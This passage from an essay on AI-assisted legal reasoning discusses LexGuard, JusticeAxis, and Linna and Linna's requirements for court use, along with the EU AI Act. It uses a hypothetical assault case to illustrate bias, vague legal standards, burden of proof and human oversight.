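The same weakness limits LexGuard's protection against bias. The formal rules have no field for a defendant's wealth or sex, so these traits can't affect the solver directly. They could still affect which facts the model extracts, for example by making it more likely to record a poor defendant's act as intentional.

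Fixed fields make mistakes easier to find. A lawyer who saw "voluntary surrender: true" could compare it with the sentence about the arrest and correct it in a minute. LexGuard averages 107 seconds and 8 cents per case, which leaves room for that check.

### Standards that resist formal rules

Z3 can easily check whether someone sold more than ten grams of a drug, but not whether Charlie's death was "too remote or accidental" a result of Andy's chase, because the Model Penal Code gives no measure of remoteness. A developer could add a "too remote" field, but the answer to the hardest question in the case would then depend on how the language model filled it in.

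Learned Hand's formula for negligence has the same problem. A program can compare the cost of Dana's warning sign with the expected cost of a fall, but someone has to estimate the chance of a fall and put a price on the injury, so the argument about whether Dana was careless becomes an argument about those two estimates.

Chen, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that LexGuard doesn't yet cover case law or open-textured terms, meaning words such as "reasonable" whose application the law leaves open. Lawmakers often choose such words deliberately, so giving the words a precise definition would change the law.

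Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, argue that terms like "reasonable" are "the antithesis of what LLMs do well". They think better search can't help because no reference work covers every situation, and teams of AI agents can't help because nobody can break "reasonable" down into well-defined factors. They ran no experiments. Their claim seems too strong because models' estimates of reasonable amounts were often close to ordinary people's, although some were far off.

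Justification is the harder problem. A landlord who loses a case is entitled to know why 24 hours' notice was too short, and the fact that most people would say it was is only part of the explanation.

*JusticeAxis* (2026) separates the two kinds of decision. Its judge model may rely only on facts established at an earlier stage, and must connect them to the statute it cites. It also receives guidance on how courts have treated comparable circumstances, because the same facts can lead to different outcomes once a judge weighs seriousness, mitigation and local practice. This guidance is sensible for sentencing, where both 9 and 14 months for Andy might be lawful, but it could lead the model to copy the courts' mistakes.

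A developer can still test a model on a question with no single right answer. Suppose Andy stops chasing Charlie, and Charlie meets Bob one minute later in one version and three hours later in another. Lawyers may disagree about whether Andy is responsible for the death in the first version, but none would consider him more responsible in the second, so a model that rated him more responsible there would be wrong.

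### What a court would need

A court would need more from a model than accuracy on a set of past cases. Linna and Linna write that a court's decisions must be impartial, predictable and open to scrutiny by the parties, higher courts and the public. They derive several requirements from this, and Andy's case raises at least four of them.

The model has to apply the right version of the law. The attack took place in December 2013, so a court would start with the law in force then. The date doesn't affect whether Andy bit Charlie, but a model that ignored it could apply a later statute.

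To reason in line with legal norms, a model would have to deal with disputed or incomplete evidence. Nearly all the experiments on models give them settled facts, but in a trial over a fight, a person accused of biting someone might deny it, and a witness might have seen only part of the fight. Linna and Linna doubt that models can assess a witness from a transcript.

A model must also apply the burden of proof. A judge can't refuse to decide because the evidence is unclear. If nothing shows that Andy and Bob planned the violence together, the model should record the plan as unproven rather than guess. Linna and Linna suggest using a model's token probabilities to detect uncertainty. That could help flag doubtful answers, but a model may be 95% confident that a court would convict even if the evidence doesn't prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

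Both sides must also be able to challenge how the model reached its answer. Linna and Linna argue that the prompt becomes evidence, since a small change in its wording can change the result. Andy's lawyer would need the prompt and the exact model version to rerun the case without Bob's blow.

Linna and Linna see two useful roles for current models. The models could handle large numbers of simple disputes, such as consumer claims of up to about €10,000 over faulty goods, with a person available to check any result that a party contests. In harder cases, they could act as a "sparring partner" that challenges an expert's arguments. A homicide with two attackers is one of these harder cases.

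Official rules are consistent with this. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) treats a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The provider must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, and the Act's preamble leaves the final decision to a human. In the version adopted in 2024, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so courts and providers need to check which date applies.

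The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify how reliably a system must distinguish one defendant's acts from another's. A court that wanted to use such a system would have to set its own threshold, and could start with paired cases like those in the table of conditions.
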